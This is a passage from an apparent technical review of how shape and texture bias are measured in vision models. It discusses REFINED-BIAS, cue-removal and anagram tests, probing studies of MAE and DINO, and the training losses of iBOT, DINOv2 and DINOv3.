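Another objection is that the formula for shape bias leaves out how often a model's decisions match either cue. A model that classifies 8% of the images by shape and 2% by texture has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that classifies 80% by shape and 20% by texture, even though the first hardly recognises either cue. A model's shape bias can also rise merely because it gets worse at recognising textures.

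Finally, the test allows only 16 answers, although an ImageNet classifier normally chooses among 1,000. If a model's best guess is "rabbit", which is not an allowed answer, and its second is "cat", its answer is recorded as "cat". Kim and colleagues report that, on average, ImageNet-trained CNNs recognise the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21% when all labels are available. With the restricted labels, the figures are 20% and 30%. Many of the answers that count towards shape bias are therefore not those the models would normally give.

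### Separate scores for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows one cue at a time. Its shape images are white contours on a black background, and its texture images are rearranged pieces from the inside of an object. The shape images cover ten classes that are easy to recognise by form, such as hourglass, and the texture images cover ten with a distinctive surface, such as strawberry. Each class has 300 images. People recognised the shapes with 99% accuracy (kappa 0.98) and the textures with 87% (kappa 0.80).

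For each image, the model ranks all its labels from most to least likely. If the correct label of shape image $i$ has rank $r_i$, the model's shape sensitivity over $N$ images is

$$S_{\text{shape}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Ranks of 1, 2 and 10 on three images, for example, give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.53. The calculation for texture is the same, and the shape preference is

$$\frac{S_{\text{shape}}}{S_{\text{shape}}+S_{\text{texture}}}$$

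This preference is also a ratio and can mislead in the same way as the old one, but the two sensitivities show how it arose. The table compares some of the ResNet-50 models that Kim and colleagues tested. The last column follows from the models' sensitivities.

| Training | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | New shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% |
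| MoCo v3 | 31% | 0.61 | 0.44 | 58% |
| SimCLR v2 | 25% | 0.59 | 0.43 | 58% |
| DINO | 16% | 0.67 | 0.53 | 56% |
| Adversarial (strong) | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% |

The adversarially trained model shows the problem with the old score, cue-conflict shape bias. It scores more than three times as high as the baseline but recognises pure shapes less well.

As a group, the three contrastive models do not differ significantly from the baseline on the cue-conflict test (p = 0.68), but they prefer shape significantly more on the new test (p = 0.009). The sensitivities suggest that the cause of this preference differs between models. DINO is clearly better than the baseline at recognising shapes. MoCo v3 and SimCLR v2 are only slightly better, and their preference comes mostly from being worse at recognising textures. They may be worse at textures because they were trained to ignore blur and colour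 changes.

This result is somewhat circular as evidence that contrastive training favours shape. Kim and colleagues expected that outcome because of the distortions, and they treated the agreement as a sign that their benchmark works. Their result also depends on the choice of classes. With less distinctive classes, the contrastive models no longer differed significantly from the baseline (p = 0.71). Kim and colleagues also ran two other alternatives to the cue-conflict test for comparison, and neither showed a significant difference for the contrastive models.

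REFINED-BIAS also does not measure which cue a model follows when shape and texture conflict. A model might recognise an hourglass from its contours and a strawberry from its surface equally well, yet always follow the texture when both cues are present. REFINED-BIAS would show no preference in that case, whereas a well-made cue-conflict image would show the preference for texture.

Kim and colleagues also tested six vision transformers trained on large datasets, each with a linear probe trained on ImageNet. Three were different sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on two billion image-text pairs, and three were DINOv2 models trained on 142 million images. Two of the three OpenCLIP models did not significantly prefer shape on the cue-conflict test, but all three did on the new test. The DINOv2 models significantly preferred shape on both tests.

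DINOv2 is trained with both a masked patch-level loss and an image-level loss, so a masked loss is compatible with a preference for shape, at least in this combination. The study includes no purely masked models, such as MAE, SimMIM or BEiT, in its main experiments or appendix, so the claim that these models favour texture is still untested on REFINED-BIAS.

Results for CNNs support part of Park and colleagues' reasoning about the reach of attention. Across CNN architectures, a larger receptive field goes with higher shape sensitivity (a rank correlation of 0.94), and a smaller one with higher texture sensitivity (0.91). A network limited to areas of 9 by 9 pixels has a shape sensitivity of 0.05, compared with 0.24 for one limited to 33 by 33. A network that cannot combine distant parts of an image can hardly recognise a large outline. However, the attention of a masked vision transformer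 is not limited in this way, because information can spread across the image over 12 layers even if every head attends locally.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding about CNNs. They share some of Kim and colleagues' objections to the cue-conflict images and add two more. First, style transfer also fills the background with the texture, so the texture takes up much more of the image than the object does. Second, participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

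Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. The test images came from the same 16 classes as the cue-conflict test. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

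| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Reduced texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| ViT, supervised | 93 | 64 | 92 |
| DeiT, supervised | 94 | 73 | 93 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 |

The standard ResNet-50 loses far more accuracy under the fine shuffle than under the texture filter. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, the form of an object's parts. They suggest that this looked like a reliance on texture in the cue-conflict test because the stylised textures contain pieces of contour.

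The two sides disagree partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a mass of bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. If a network recognises the bottles by the form of a single neck, it is using texture by their definition, but local shape by the definition of Burgert and colleagues. Under either definition, the network may largely ignore the outline of the whole object.

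The filter is also a weaker alteration than the shuffle. By Burgert and colleagues' image measurements, the filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape, so the network could lose less accuracy from the filter simply because it removes less. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. When the researchers drew the grid lines from a 4 by 4 shuffle onto intact images, the standard ResNet-50 kept 81% of its accuracy, compared with 55% after the shuffle itself. The lines alone therefore account for some of the loss, although they also slightly interrupt the object's contours.

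Texture matters more when the classes are harder to tell apart. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy when a filter reduced texture and 24% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. The shuffle still lowers accuracy more than the filter does, but the filter lowers it considerably more than it did with 16 broad classes.

CLIP comes closest to the human results in every column, which Burgert and colleagues attribute to language supervision. But DeiT, which learned from labels alone, is always within three points of CLIP. The two ResNet-50 models differ much more, by 34 points on the fine shuffle, entirely because of the training recipe.

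Burgert and colleagues did not test masked vision transformers such as MAE, or contrastive models trained without language supervision. They did test ConvNeXt V2, a CNN pretrained as a masked autoencoder. It kept 65% of its accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle, against 61% for the original ConvNeXt, but the two also differ in architecture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that a model may keep its accuracy on altered images because the alteration resembles a distortion used in training. MAE learns from images with three quarters of the patches missing, so it might lose less accuracy than other models when outlines are broken, for reasons unrelated to how much it normally relies on shape.

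## Sensitivity to global structure in masked models

A network can attend locally, classify by texture and still represent how the parts of an image fit together. Attention distance describes one layer at a time, and a shape-bias score depends on the classifier as well as on the features it receives. Since 2023, several groups have tested vision models on global structure more directly. MAE, usually the example of masked training in these tests, often does better than the early comparison of SimMIM with MoCo would suggest, but the best model varies from test to test.

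### How information crosses the image

Suppose every head in a ViT-B/16 lets a patch attend only to its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. After one layer, a patch token contains information from the adjacent patches. Each further layer extends this reach by one patch in every direction, because the neighbours already contain information from their own neighbours. Opposite corners of the 14 by 14 grid are 13 steps apart, so after 12 layers, with a reach of 12 patches, almost any two patches can influence each other. A patch near the centre can receive information from the whole image after seven layers.

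This influence may be very weak. If every head averaged evenly over its neighbourhood and the network did nothing else, all the patches 12 rows away would together contribute $(1/3)^{12}$, or about two millionths, of the final value. Selective heads avoid this dilution. For example, an offset head that puts all its weight on the patch above passes on that patch's content at full strength, so 12 such heads in succession could carry it 12 rows. The class token offers a shortcut because it can collect information from any patch in one layer and pass it to any other patch in the next.

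A model with local attention can therefore process an image globally, but it does not necessarily do so. Testing whether the model uses distant parts of an image requires changing those parts and observing the effect.

### Distant context in MAE's reconstructions

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, tested whether MAE's reconstructions depend on global structure. They drew a contour out of short segments, hid one segment and kept its two neighbours fixed. When they rotated five distant segments, the reconstruction of the hidden one changed, and in several cases became weaker or more diffuse. In mirror-symmetric dot patterns, they hid one dot and moved its mirror counterpart by up to 12 pixels. The reconstructed dot also moved, and it grew fainter when they removed the counterpart or disrupted the surrounding symmetry. Both results are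 based on example images rather than averages.

They measured a third case more systematically, using a cross with one arm hidden. Continuing the nearby edges would give a straight boundary, whereas matching the opposite side would restore the arm. Over 72 versions of the cross, MAE's reconstruction had a mean squared error of 0.050 relative to the symmetrical completion and 0.225 relative to the straight one. For a circle with lobes, the difference was much smaller (0.050 against 0.074).

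The preference depends on the training images. Li, Lin and colleagues continued MAE's pretraining for 500 passes through 100,000 texforms, which are images that keep some texture and coarse form but scramble the objects. The resulting model strongly preferred the straight boundary, with an error of 0.007 for that completion and 0.247 for the symmetrical one. A copy trained further on the matching natural photographs still restored the arm. Since the loss, architecture and starting weights were the same, masked training evidently teaches the model whatever helps it predict the hidden patches, rather than imposing a local solution. In natural photographs, that includes the layout of whole objects.

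The decoder, which is discarded after pretraining, could be responsible for much of this. The researchers therefore paired each model's encoder with the other's decoder and scored the results from −1 (always local) to 1 (always global). The natural-image encoder scored 0.83 with its own decoder and −0.59 with the texform decoder. The texform encoder scored −0.97 with the natural-image decoder. So the encoder matters as well as the decoder, although a mismatched pair may also fail because the decoder cannot decode the other encoder's vectors.

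### Illusory contours

The encoder's activations provide further evidence. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested MAE on the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion made of three black discs, each with a wedge cut out. When the wedges line up, people see a bright triangle, although most of its outline is missing. The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce the outputs of selected attention heads in a ViT-B encoder to three dimensions, which they displayed as colours. The triangle stood out when the wedges lined up but not when they were misaligned. The middle of the triangle is blank in both cases, so the difference must come from other parts of the image.

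The first principal component also separated objects from background in 1,495 photographs. In ambiguous drawings, it tended to place convex regions on the object side, which agrees with human perception. Adding a margin around one of the drawings reversed the assignment, so it depended on the surroundings. A convolutional network trained as a masked autoencoder, which has no attention heads, separated objects from background similarly.

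Li, Wen and colleagues call the link between these responses and sensitivity to global structure correlational. They also used handmade images, and their examples include no contrastive model, so the results show that MAE can respond this way but not that masked training is required. Some of the underlying mechanisms are probably common to all the model families. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) found attention heads that track a continuous contour between neighbouring patches in MAE, DINO, CLIP and supervised models, mostly in the first four layers.

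### The odd-one-out test

Li, Wen and colleagues compared models using the Distorted Spatial Relationship Testbench (DiSRT), which *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) had introduced under another name. Each trial has one photograph and two synthetic images with the same local patterns in a different arrangement.

The synthetic images start as random noise. A program adjusts their pixels until certain statistics match those of the photograph in several layers of VGG, an older convolutional network. If $A_a(p)$ is the activation of channel $a$ at position $p$, the statistic for channels $a$ and $b$ is

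$$G_{ab} = \sum_p A_a(p)\,A_b(p)$$

This sum records which features occur together but not where. The result might contain an owl's eyes and feathers without forming an owl. Starting from different noise gives a second image with another arrangement.

The tested model turns each image into a feature vector $F_i$. Its answer is the image with the largest average cosine distance from the other two:

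$$D_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(1-\frac{F_i\cdot F_j}{\lVert F_i\rVert\,\lVert F_j\rVert}\right)$$

The correct answer is the photograph. Suppose its distances from the synthetic images A and B are 0.5 and 0.4, and A and B are 0.2 apart. Then the photograph scores 0.45, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.30, so the model chooses the photograph. If A and B were 0.45 apart instead, A would score 0.475 and the model would choose it, although the photograph's distances are unchanged. A model succeeds only when the two synthetic images are closer to each other than either is to the photograph.

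The table shows some of the results from Wen and colleagues, in per cent. Guessing would give 33%.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-B | 93.7 |
| Humans | 85.5 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 74.9 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 69.4 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylised images | 52.6 |

The last row is surprising because training on stylised images gives a high shape bias on the cue-conflict test. A network can evidently learn to ignore texture without becoming more sensitive to the arrangement of parts. The human score is a less informative benchmark because the 32 participants saw each set of images for only 0.8 seconds.

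Li, Wen and colleagues also ran the test on individual attention heads in every layer. MAE's score stays high from the first layer to the last. OpenCLIP models trained on two billion image-text pairs lose some sensitivity in the last few layers. DINOv2's score peaks in its intermediate layers and ends well below those of MAE and CLIP. Supervised models lose the most sensitivity.

Fine-tuning for ImageNet classification lowered the final score of both masked autoencoders and CLIP models. In a CLIP ViT-L, the drop occurred in the last few layers. Fine-tuning adapts these layers to classification, which rarely requires them to preserve the arrangement of parts.

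### Whether artefacts can solve the test

The layer-by-layer results also cast doubt on the test. In supervised vision transformers, heads in the early layers score almost 100%. Li, Wen and colleagues conclude that these models capture global structure early and later lose it. But a head in the first layer works on patches that have passed through little more than one linear map, so it seems unlikely to represent the arrangement of an object's parts.

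A simpler explanation is that the synthetic images share something the photograph lacks. Both come from the same optimisation program, which may leave a characteristic grain. Both also spread the photograph's patterns over the whole frame, whereas a photograph often has a detailed object on a plain background. Either property would satisfy the test by bringing the two synthetic images closer together.

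This would also explain why MAE does so well. Training a network to predict pixels tends to favour keeping fine detail in its last layers, while training it to classify tends to favour discarding that detail. MAE could therefore score highly by retaining low-level traces of the synthesis, without being especially sensitive to global structure.

Wen and colleagues offer another explanation, inferring that MAE preserves spatial information. They trained a small network to read each patch's coordinates from its token and found that this stays easy throughout MAE but becomes much harder in the later layers of a supervised model. However, the patch positions are the same in all three images of a trial, so they help only if the model combines them with what each patch shows. The decoding test doesn't measure whether the model does this.

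Wen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with synthetic images as 1,000 additional classes. Its score rose from 69.4% to 98.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was almost the same as a comparable network's. Their sensitivity maps suggest that the network learned to use larger parts of the object. But it was trained to distinguish photographs from synthetic images, so it could also have learned to detect the synthesis. A useful control would be to test an untrained network or a classifier that uses only simple pixel statistics. If either scored close to 100%, the test would not be measuring the perception of objects.

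### Figure and ground without texture

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. The researchers trained a linear probe on each layer of 25 vision transformers to decide whether a patch belongs to the main object (the figure) or the background (the ground). They trained the probes on natural photographs, chose each model's best layer using held-out photographs, and applied the probes to artificial images without retraining them.

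In one set of images, they kept the outlines from the photographs and filled the regions with random textures or colours. A probe that had learned to recognise fur or grass would fail here. Other sets isolated a single shape cue:

- Surroundedness: a random shape lies entirely within the background.
- Convexity: a curved boundary divides the image into a convex and a concave region.
- Symmetry: columns with mirror-symmetric edges alternate with asymmetric ones.
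- Parallelism: stripes of constant width lie on a background.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The group values are averages of the paper's results for individual models. The last row gives the best result from simple rules based on a region's size or position.

| Models | Photographs | Replaced textures | Surroundedness | Convexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-B | 97.9 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 64.4 |
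| MAE, ViT-L | 98.1 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 62.2 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 97.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 | 67.2 |
| Masked group (8 models) | 97.9 | 95.8 | 95.0 | 65.7 |
| Language-supervised group (6) | 97.0 | 95.9 | 94.6 | 65.8 |
| DINO family (5) | 97.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 64.8 |
| Supervised group (6) | 97.3 | 90.8 | 87.2 | 60.1 |
| Best simple rule | 92.4 | 94.4 | 72.1 | 55.0 |

MAE doesn't need familiar textures to separate an object from its background. The result for surroundedness is the most convincing, because no simple rule comes close to matching it. When textures are replaced, by contrast, a rule based on region size is right 94.4% of the time, almost as often as the larger MAE. MAE has a modest preference for convex regions, and it scores between 50% and 53% on symmetry and parallelism, which is close to chance.

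These probes also avoid the main weakness of DiSRT. Probes on early layers do fairly well on photographs but are at about chance on the artificial images, and only probes on deeper layers generalise. One would expect this if the task requires information from many patches.

The paper is inconsistent about the effect of pretraining. Its introduction reports no clear influence of the pretraining task, but its results section finds significant differences and suggests that masked models perform best overall. The detailed statistics support a narrower conclusion. The masked group is significantly better than the language-supervised group only on photographs (p = 0.008), and it never differs significantly from the DINO family. It is significantly better than the supervised group with replaced textures (p = 0.030) and on convexity (p = 0.025), but so is the language-supervised group. The clearest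 pattern is that supervised models depend more on texture, although DeiT III does much better than the other supervised models.

The masked group also mixes training methods. EVA-02 learned to predict CLIP's features for hidden patches. BEiT-3 learned from masked images and text and was then fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. According to their checkpoint names, the two BEiT models were fine-tuned on ImageNet-22k labels. Only the two MAE models learned from unlabelled pixels alone. The group's best results with replaced textures come from the larger versions of BEiT-3 (98.6%) and EVA-02 (97.5%).

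Comparing the base-sized MAE and DINO models is fairer, since both were trained on ImageNet-1K without labels. MAE scores two points higher when textures are replaced, DINO scores nearly three points higher on convexity, and the two are almost equal on surroundedness. These results give no evidence that masked training produces a texture-based representation and self-distillation a shape-based one.

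A probe only shows that the information is available in some layer. When the researchers trained probes directly on the convexity images, the accuracy of the base-sized MAE rose from 64.4% to 91.9%. So MAE's features distinguish convex from concave regions quite well, but the direction that separates figure from ground in photographs captures little of that distinction.

### Which patches belong to the same object

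MAE does less well at keeping several objects apart, which is harder than separating one object from its background. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide whether two patch tokens belong to the same object. The best probe multiplied the two vectors through a learned matrix, much as attention compares a query with a key. Always answering "different" would have given 72.6% accuracy. The probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2, 84.2% on a supervised model and 82.9% on CLIP, all ViT-L models. It reached only 76.3% on MAE, with the best result coming from a layer near the start of the network.

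Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found a similar difference. A probe scored a random same-object pair higher than a random different-object pair with probability 0.85 for CLIP and 0.54 for MAE, where chance is 0.5. But Singal tested only one layer per model in this comparison, and the choice of layer matters if MAE's signal peaks early.

Singal also showed that the signal weakens with distance in models that have it. In DINOv3, the probe's average probability that two patches of one object belong together fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. CLIP showed a similar decline. Global attention in the late layers therefore doesn't ensure that a model treats a large object as a unit.

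A third study is more favourable to MAE. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) placed two dots on a photograph and asked whether they lay on the same object. The distances between the dots were matched for "same" and "different" trials, so that distance alone would not reveal the answer. A small neural network received the two patch tokens from the vision transformer's last layer and learned the task from about 30,000 examples. The table gives its accuracy for ViT-B models on 1,020 new trials, half of them "same".

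| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 91.9 |
| DINOv2 | 89.0 |
| MAE | 80.7 |
| DINO | 76.5 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 72.2 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1K | 70.6 |

MAE outperforms both DINO and the supervised models here. The studies differ in model size and in how they chose the pairs, but the probe probably matters too. Adeli and colleagues used a nonlinear network that can transform the tokens before comparing them, while the first study's probe had to compare them more directly. MAE may well encode which object a patch belongs to in a form that a simple comparison misses, just as linear probes understate the class information in its features.

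### Visual anagrams

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that, unlike the previous ones, requires a model to name an object from the arrangement of its parts. A visual anagram is a pair of images made of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. An image generator makes each pair by removing noise from a single image, guided by two prompts, one for each arrangement, until both objects are recognisable.

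The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which the model classifies both images correctly:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

$f(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$, $y$ is the correct class, and the bracket is 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. A model that uses only the pieces gives the same answer to both images and scores 0. With nine classes, random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. Ignoring texture doesn't raise the score, which measures correct answers rather than a preference for shape over texture.

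Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models on 72 pairs, so each pair is worth about 1.4 points.

| Model | Configural shape score (%) |
|---|---|
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP, G/14 | 77.8 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | 61.1 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 23.6 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 16.7 |
| BagNet-33 | 5.5 |

SigLIP and the supervised ViT-B/16 have similar ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%) but very different scores. BagNet-33, a convolutional network that cannot combine information from areas larger than 33 by 33 pixels, scores near chance, which makes it unlikely that models solve the anagrams from small details where two pieces meet.

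The 86 models include MAE, BEiT and BEiT v2, but Doshi and colleagues single out DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP as the strongest families. This is weak evidence about masked pretraining, because the models classified images in different ways. MAE and BEiT used classifier heads from fine-tuned versions, DINOv2 used the classifier supplied with its pretrained network, and SigLIP compared images with class names. If fine-tuning makes a network less sensitive to arrangement, as it does on DiSRT, it could also have lowered MAE's configural shape score.

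### Blocking short-range or long-range attention

Doshi and colleagues then examined how DINOv2 solves the anagrams. One layer at a time, they let each patch attend only to patches within one or two steps, or only to patches beyond that distance. They left the class token's attention unrestricted.

Restricting DINOv2's attention to nearby patches in a middle layer sharply reduced its configural shape score and changed its class token considerably. Restricting attention to distant patches had little effect on either. Early and late layers were less sensitive. In the supervised ViT-B/16, restricting attention to nearby patches had less effect. Doshi and colleagues conclude that long-range attention in the middle layers is necessary for recognising the arrangement of an object's parts.

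The two restrictions differ greatly in size, however. Counting horizontal and vertical steps, 13 patches lie within two steps of a central patch, including the patch itself. DINOv2 divides the image into 256 patches, so one condition leaves about 5% of them and the other about 95%. Some of the drop in score may come from removing so much input. Keeping 13 distant patches instead of 13 nearby ones would show whether distance matters. The difference between the two models is more informative because both faced the same restrictions. However, the supervised model started with a much lower score, so it had less room to fall.

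The researchers blocked long-range attention at test time, after DINOv2 had learned to rely on it in its middle layers, and the other layers could not replace it. This doesn't show that a network trained to attend locally would fail, since such a network might pass the same information gradually over many layers. Running the experiment on MAE would test this. If MAE relies on such gradual transfer, confining one layer to nearby patches should do relatively little harm.

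### What counts as shape in each test

DINOv2 is among the best models on anagrams but does worse than MAE on DiSRT. The tests reward almost opposite properties of the final representation, which may help explain the difference. In the anagram test, the model has to give different labels to images made of the same pieces. Doshi and colleagues found that high-scoring models have final vectors that depend strongly on the object's category (r = 0.80) and little on which pieces the image contains (r = −0.70). DiSRT's synthetic images have no object categories, and the model has to treat two different scrambled images as similar. This favours a representation that preserves local patterns or traces of the synthesis. A representation based on objects may encode the two scrambled images as different objects and so place them far apart.

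The effect of sparsity also suggests that DiSRT and the anagram test measure different abilities. Li, Wen and colleagues kept only the strongest activations in some layers of a fine-tuned masked ConvNeXt, which raised its DiSRT score from 69.8% to 94.6%. Doshi and colleagues tested networks with a similar restriction and found a higher shape bias but no improvement on anagrams. The networks differed, but a general gain in sensitivity to arrangement should have appeared in both tests.

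"Shape" has a different meaning in each of the other two cases. In the cue-conflict test, it means the cue that determines the answer when shape and texture disagree. In the figure-ground study, it means the form of a boundary, whether or not the model can name the object. That study's probes can also read from the layer where the information is clearest, which suits MAE, whereas the anagram test depends on what reaches the classifier.

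None of these newer comparisons includes SimMIM, which provided most of the early evidence for local attention and texture bias. MAE shows that a masked model can be sensitive to global structure, but its separate decoder may let the encoder keep information that SimMIM's last layers lose in predicting pixels.

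## Models trained with both kinds of objective

SimMIM and MoCo v3 are convenient to compare because each uses only one kind of loss. Many current vision transformers, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, are trained with both an image-level loss and a masked patch-level loss. These models often don't fall between models trained with only one of the losses, although they should if the two losses had opposite effects. For example, DINOv2 is shape-biased in cue tests, but the version with registers has more persistently local attention than MAE.

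### Mixing the MoCo and SimMIM losses

Park and colleagues trained a ViT-B on a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{SimMIM}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{MoCo}}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives SimMIM and setting it to 1 gives MoCo. Models trained with intermediate values outperformed both on ImageNet, in linear probing and in fine-tuning.

The layer-by-layer analysis covers the mixture with $\lambda = 0.2$. In the early layers of this model, attention depends on the query and the high-frequency amplitude of the tokens rises, as in a masked model. In the last layers, attention collapses and the amplitude falls, as in a contrastive model. The collapse need not prevent the network from predicting pixels, because collapsed attention shifts all tokens together and can preserve differences between patches that arose in earlier layers.

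Unless the losses are rescaled first, even a small $\lambda$ gives the contrastive loss considerable influence. InfoNCE with 1,024 candidates is about ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9 when the model cannot tell them apart, whereas the mean absolute error on normalised pixels is usually below 1. A weight of 0.2 therefore does not mean that the contrastive loss provides a fifth of the training signal.

The mixture also did better on two other datasets. The table gives accuracy on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of species photographs, and, for ADE20K, mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures how well predicted regions overlap with the labelled ones. Both are in per cent.

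| Training | iNaturalist 2018 | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| SimMIM | 62.1 | 35.4 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.2 | 68.8 | 42.2 |
| MoCo | 66.2 | 39.7 |

SimMIM's low ADE20K score is odd, because Park and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that masked models are better at tasks that need a prediction for each location. The mixture was pretrained for only 100 passes through ImageNet. If the two pure models had the same schedule, SimMIM may not have had enough training.

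### Copying from two teachers

*Hybrid Distillation* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two kinds of model after pretraining by training a new ViT-B to imitate MAE and either CLIP or the supervised DeiT. In layer 12, the student matches the output features of CLIP or DeiT. In layers 10 and 11, it matches MAE's query–key products, which determine how much each patch attends to every other patch.

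With CLIP and MAE as teachers, the student's attention depends strongly on the query in layers 10 and 11, then becomes uniform in layer 12. In the mixture of MoCo and SimMIM, by contrast, the layers that resemble a masked model come early.

Shi and colleagues also tested in which layers MAE's attention is most useful, with DeiT as the other teacher. Copying DeiT's features alone gave an average precision of 47.5 on COCO, an object-detection benchmark. Adding MAE's query–key products gave 47.4 in layers 1–3, 48.3 in layers 5–7 and 50.0 in layers 10 and 11. Using DeiT's own query–key products instead lowered the score to 46.8, so the gain came from MAE's attention and not merely from an additional target.

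The student of both CLIP and MAE reached 51.5% mIoU on ADE20K, compared with 50.3% for a student of CLIP alone and 47.8% for a student of MAE alone. On ImageNet, it was only slightly better than the student of CLIP alone, at 85.1% against 84.8%. Attention that varies between patches in the late layers therefore seems to help mainly when the task depends on location.

Shi and colleagues also hid patches and trained a student to predict the features of an already trained supervised or contrastive model at those positions, instead of the pixels. The student's attention was no more varied than when it copied the features without masking. They conclude that the variety in masked models comes from low-level targets such as pixels, not from masking. If this held generally, DINOv2 should also lack varied attention, because its masked loss uses learned features as targets.

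### The losses of iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3

*iBOT* (2021) extends DINO's student and teacher to patch tokens. The teacher receives a complete crop of the image, and the student receives the same crop with some patches hidden. At each hidden position $r$, a small extra network turns the teacher's patch token into a probability distribution $q_r$, as DINO does with the class token. The student produces a distribution $p_r$ in the same way. With $M$ as the set of hidden positions, the loss is

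$$L_{\text{iBOT}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{r\in M}\sum_k q_{r,k}\,\log p_{r,k}$$

iBOT adds this to DINO's loss on the class token. Unlike BEiT's fixed tokenizer, iBOT's teacher changes along with the student.

The teacher processes the whole crop, so its target for a patch can reflect the surrounding object. For example, two patches of fur with different shades might have nearly the same target. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* that a student can therefore predict the targets well while becoming less sensitive to differences within an object.

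DINOv2 keeps both losses but replaces the centring of the teacher's outputs with the Sinkhorn–Knopp procedure, which rescales the outputs until each target sums to one and the batch as a whole uses all outputs about equally. It also adds the KoLeo regulariser, which spreads the class-token features of a batch apart. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a model with about one billion parameters this way and then distilled it into smaller ones.

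Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, began with nearly the same loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DINO}} + L_{\text{iBOT}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{KoLeo}}$$

The main model has 6.7 billion parameters. Its ImageNet accuracy kept rising during training, but its segmentation accuracy declined after about 200,000 steps. The patch tokens became more similar to the class token and to patch tokens from unrelated parts of the image. The patch-level loss evidently did not keep the patch tokens distinct over a long training run.

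Gram anchoring counteracts this by preserving the similarities between patches from an earlier stage of training. Let each row of $X_S$ be one of the student's patch tokens, scaled to length one, and let $X_G$ hold the tokens of an earlier copy of the model. The matrix $X_S X_S^{\top}$, called the Gram matrix, then contains the similarity of every pair of patches. The additional loss is the squared difference between the two matrices, summed over all entries:

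$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

Suppose an image has two patches on a dog and one on grass. The similarity between each dog patch and the grass is 0.1 in the earlier model and 0.6 in the student, while the similarity between the dog patches is the same in both. The two dog–grass pairs each appear twice in the matrix, so the loss is 4 × 0.5² = 1. Rotating all the student's tokens together would not change the loss, because the loss constrains only the relations between patches, not the features themselves.

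Siméoni and colleagues added this loss after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. With a linear classifier on the patch tokens, mIoU on ADE20K rose from 50.3% to 53.6%. It reached 55.7% when they gave the earlier model images at twice the resolution and reduced its feature maps to the student's size. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%.

Researchers who study DINOv3 usually work with the Base and Large models. Siméoni and colleagues distilled both from the largest model, the teacher, and did not use Gram anchoring during distillation because the patch tokens did not deteriorate. Any effect of Gram anchoring on the Base and Large models must therefore come through the teacher.

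### Adding only the patch-level loss

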